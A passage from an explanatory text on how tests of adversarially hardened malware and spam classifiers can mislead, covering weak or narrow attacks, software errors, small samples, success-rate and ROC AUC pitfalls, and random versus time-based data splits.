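The participants were much less successful than the simulated attackers that RAD usually trains against. Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings. That may be true of casual attackers, but the comparison is uneven because the simulated attackers knew the filter, while the participants had 20 attempts and little reason to persist. Professional spammers have more practice, more attempts and more to gain.

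### How a test can make a defence look strong

The most common mistake is to test a hardened classifier on evasions of the original. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, SL2013 was retrained each round on all the evasions found so far, yet EvadeML kept finding many new ones. EvadeML began to fail noticeably only after six rounds. Testing only on the first round's evasions would have made SL2013 look robust far too early. Even a fresh attack can be too weak, as Dbouk and Shanbhag showed for random ensembles, or too narrow, as tests with MalGAN showed for the detectors retrained on EvadeML's evasions. Testing under a single norm can mislead in the same way, as it would have with adversarial boosting.

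Software errors can also make test results misleading. An earlier study found that EvadeML evaded SL2013 every time. Tong and colleagues found that this was partly because an error gave the detector the wrong feature vectors. After they fixed it, the unhardened detector resisted 16% of attacks. This error made the detector look weaker than it was, but a similar one could just as easily hide a successful attack.

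With only 100 test files, a result of 87% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 92%. The differences between 96%, 98% and 100% in the PDF experiments could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 62% and 96% is too large for that. The files also weren't a random sample of malware, because each had to be one that the sandbox recognised reliably.

Success rates also depend on which inputs a study counts. Researchers usually attack only the malware that the classifier already detects. Suppose detector A catches 90 of 100 malicious files and an attack gets 45 of those through, while detector B catches 69 and the attack gets 30 of those through. The attack's success rate makes B look more robust, at 43% compared with 50% for A, even though A still catches 45 files under attack and B only 39. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it also counts the files that a detector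 misses without any attack.

False alarms are easy to overlook when a study reports only ROC AUC, which averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates. If 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, a detector that flags 1% of the benign ones raises 99 false alarms, about as many as there are real threats. Many security teams can't accept a higher rate, but a detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would still have an AUC of 0.99.

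Classifiers with similar AUCs can detect very different shares of malware. Pierazzi and colleagues allowed Sec-SVM to lose at most 2% of AUC compared with the ordinary SVM. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Sec-SVM may have detected fewer partly because it raised fewer false alarms, which these counts don't include.

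Finally, most tests ignore change over time. If a study splits its data at random, the classifier trains on malware from the same months as the test files, whereas a real detector has to recognise malware that appears later. Pierazzi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that random splits can inflate results for this reason. They still split their own data at random so that they could tell whether an app escaped detection because of their attack or because malware had changed. That is a sound way to study an attack, but to learn how a hardened detector will perform next year, a defender has to train it on older data and attack it with newer malware. A test over time can also include regular retraining, which changes the classifier's weights and may force the attacker to look for new benign code to copy.
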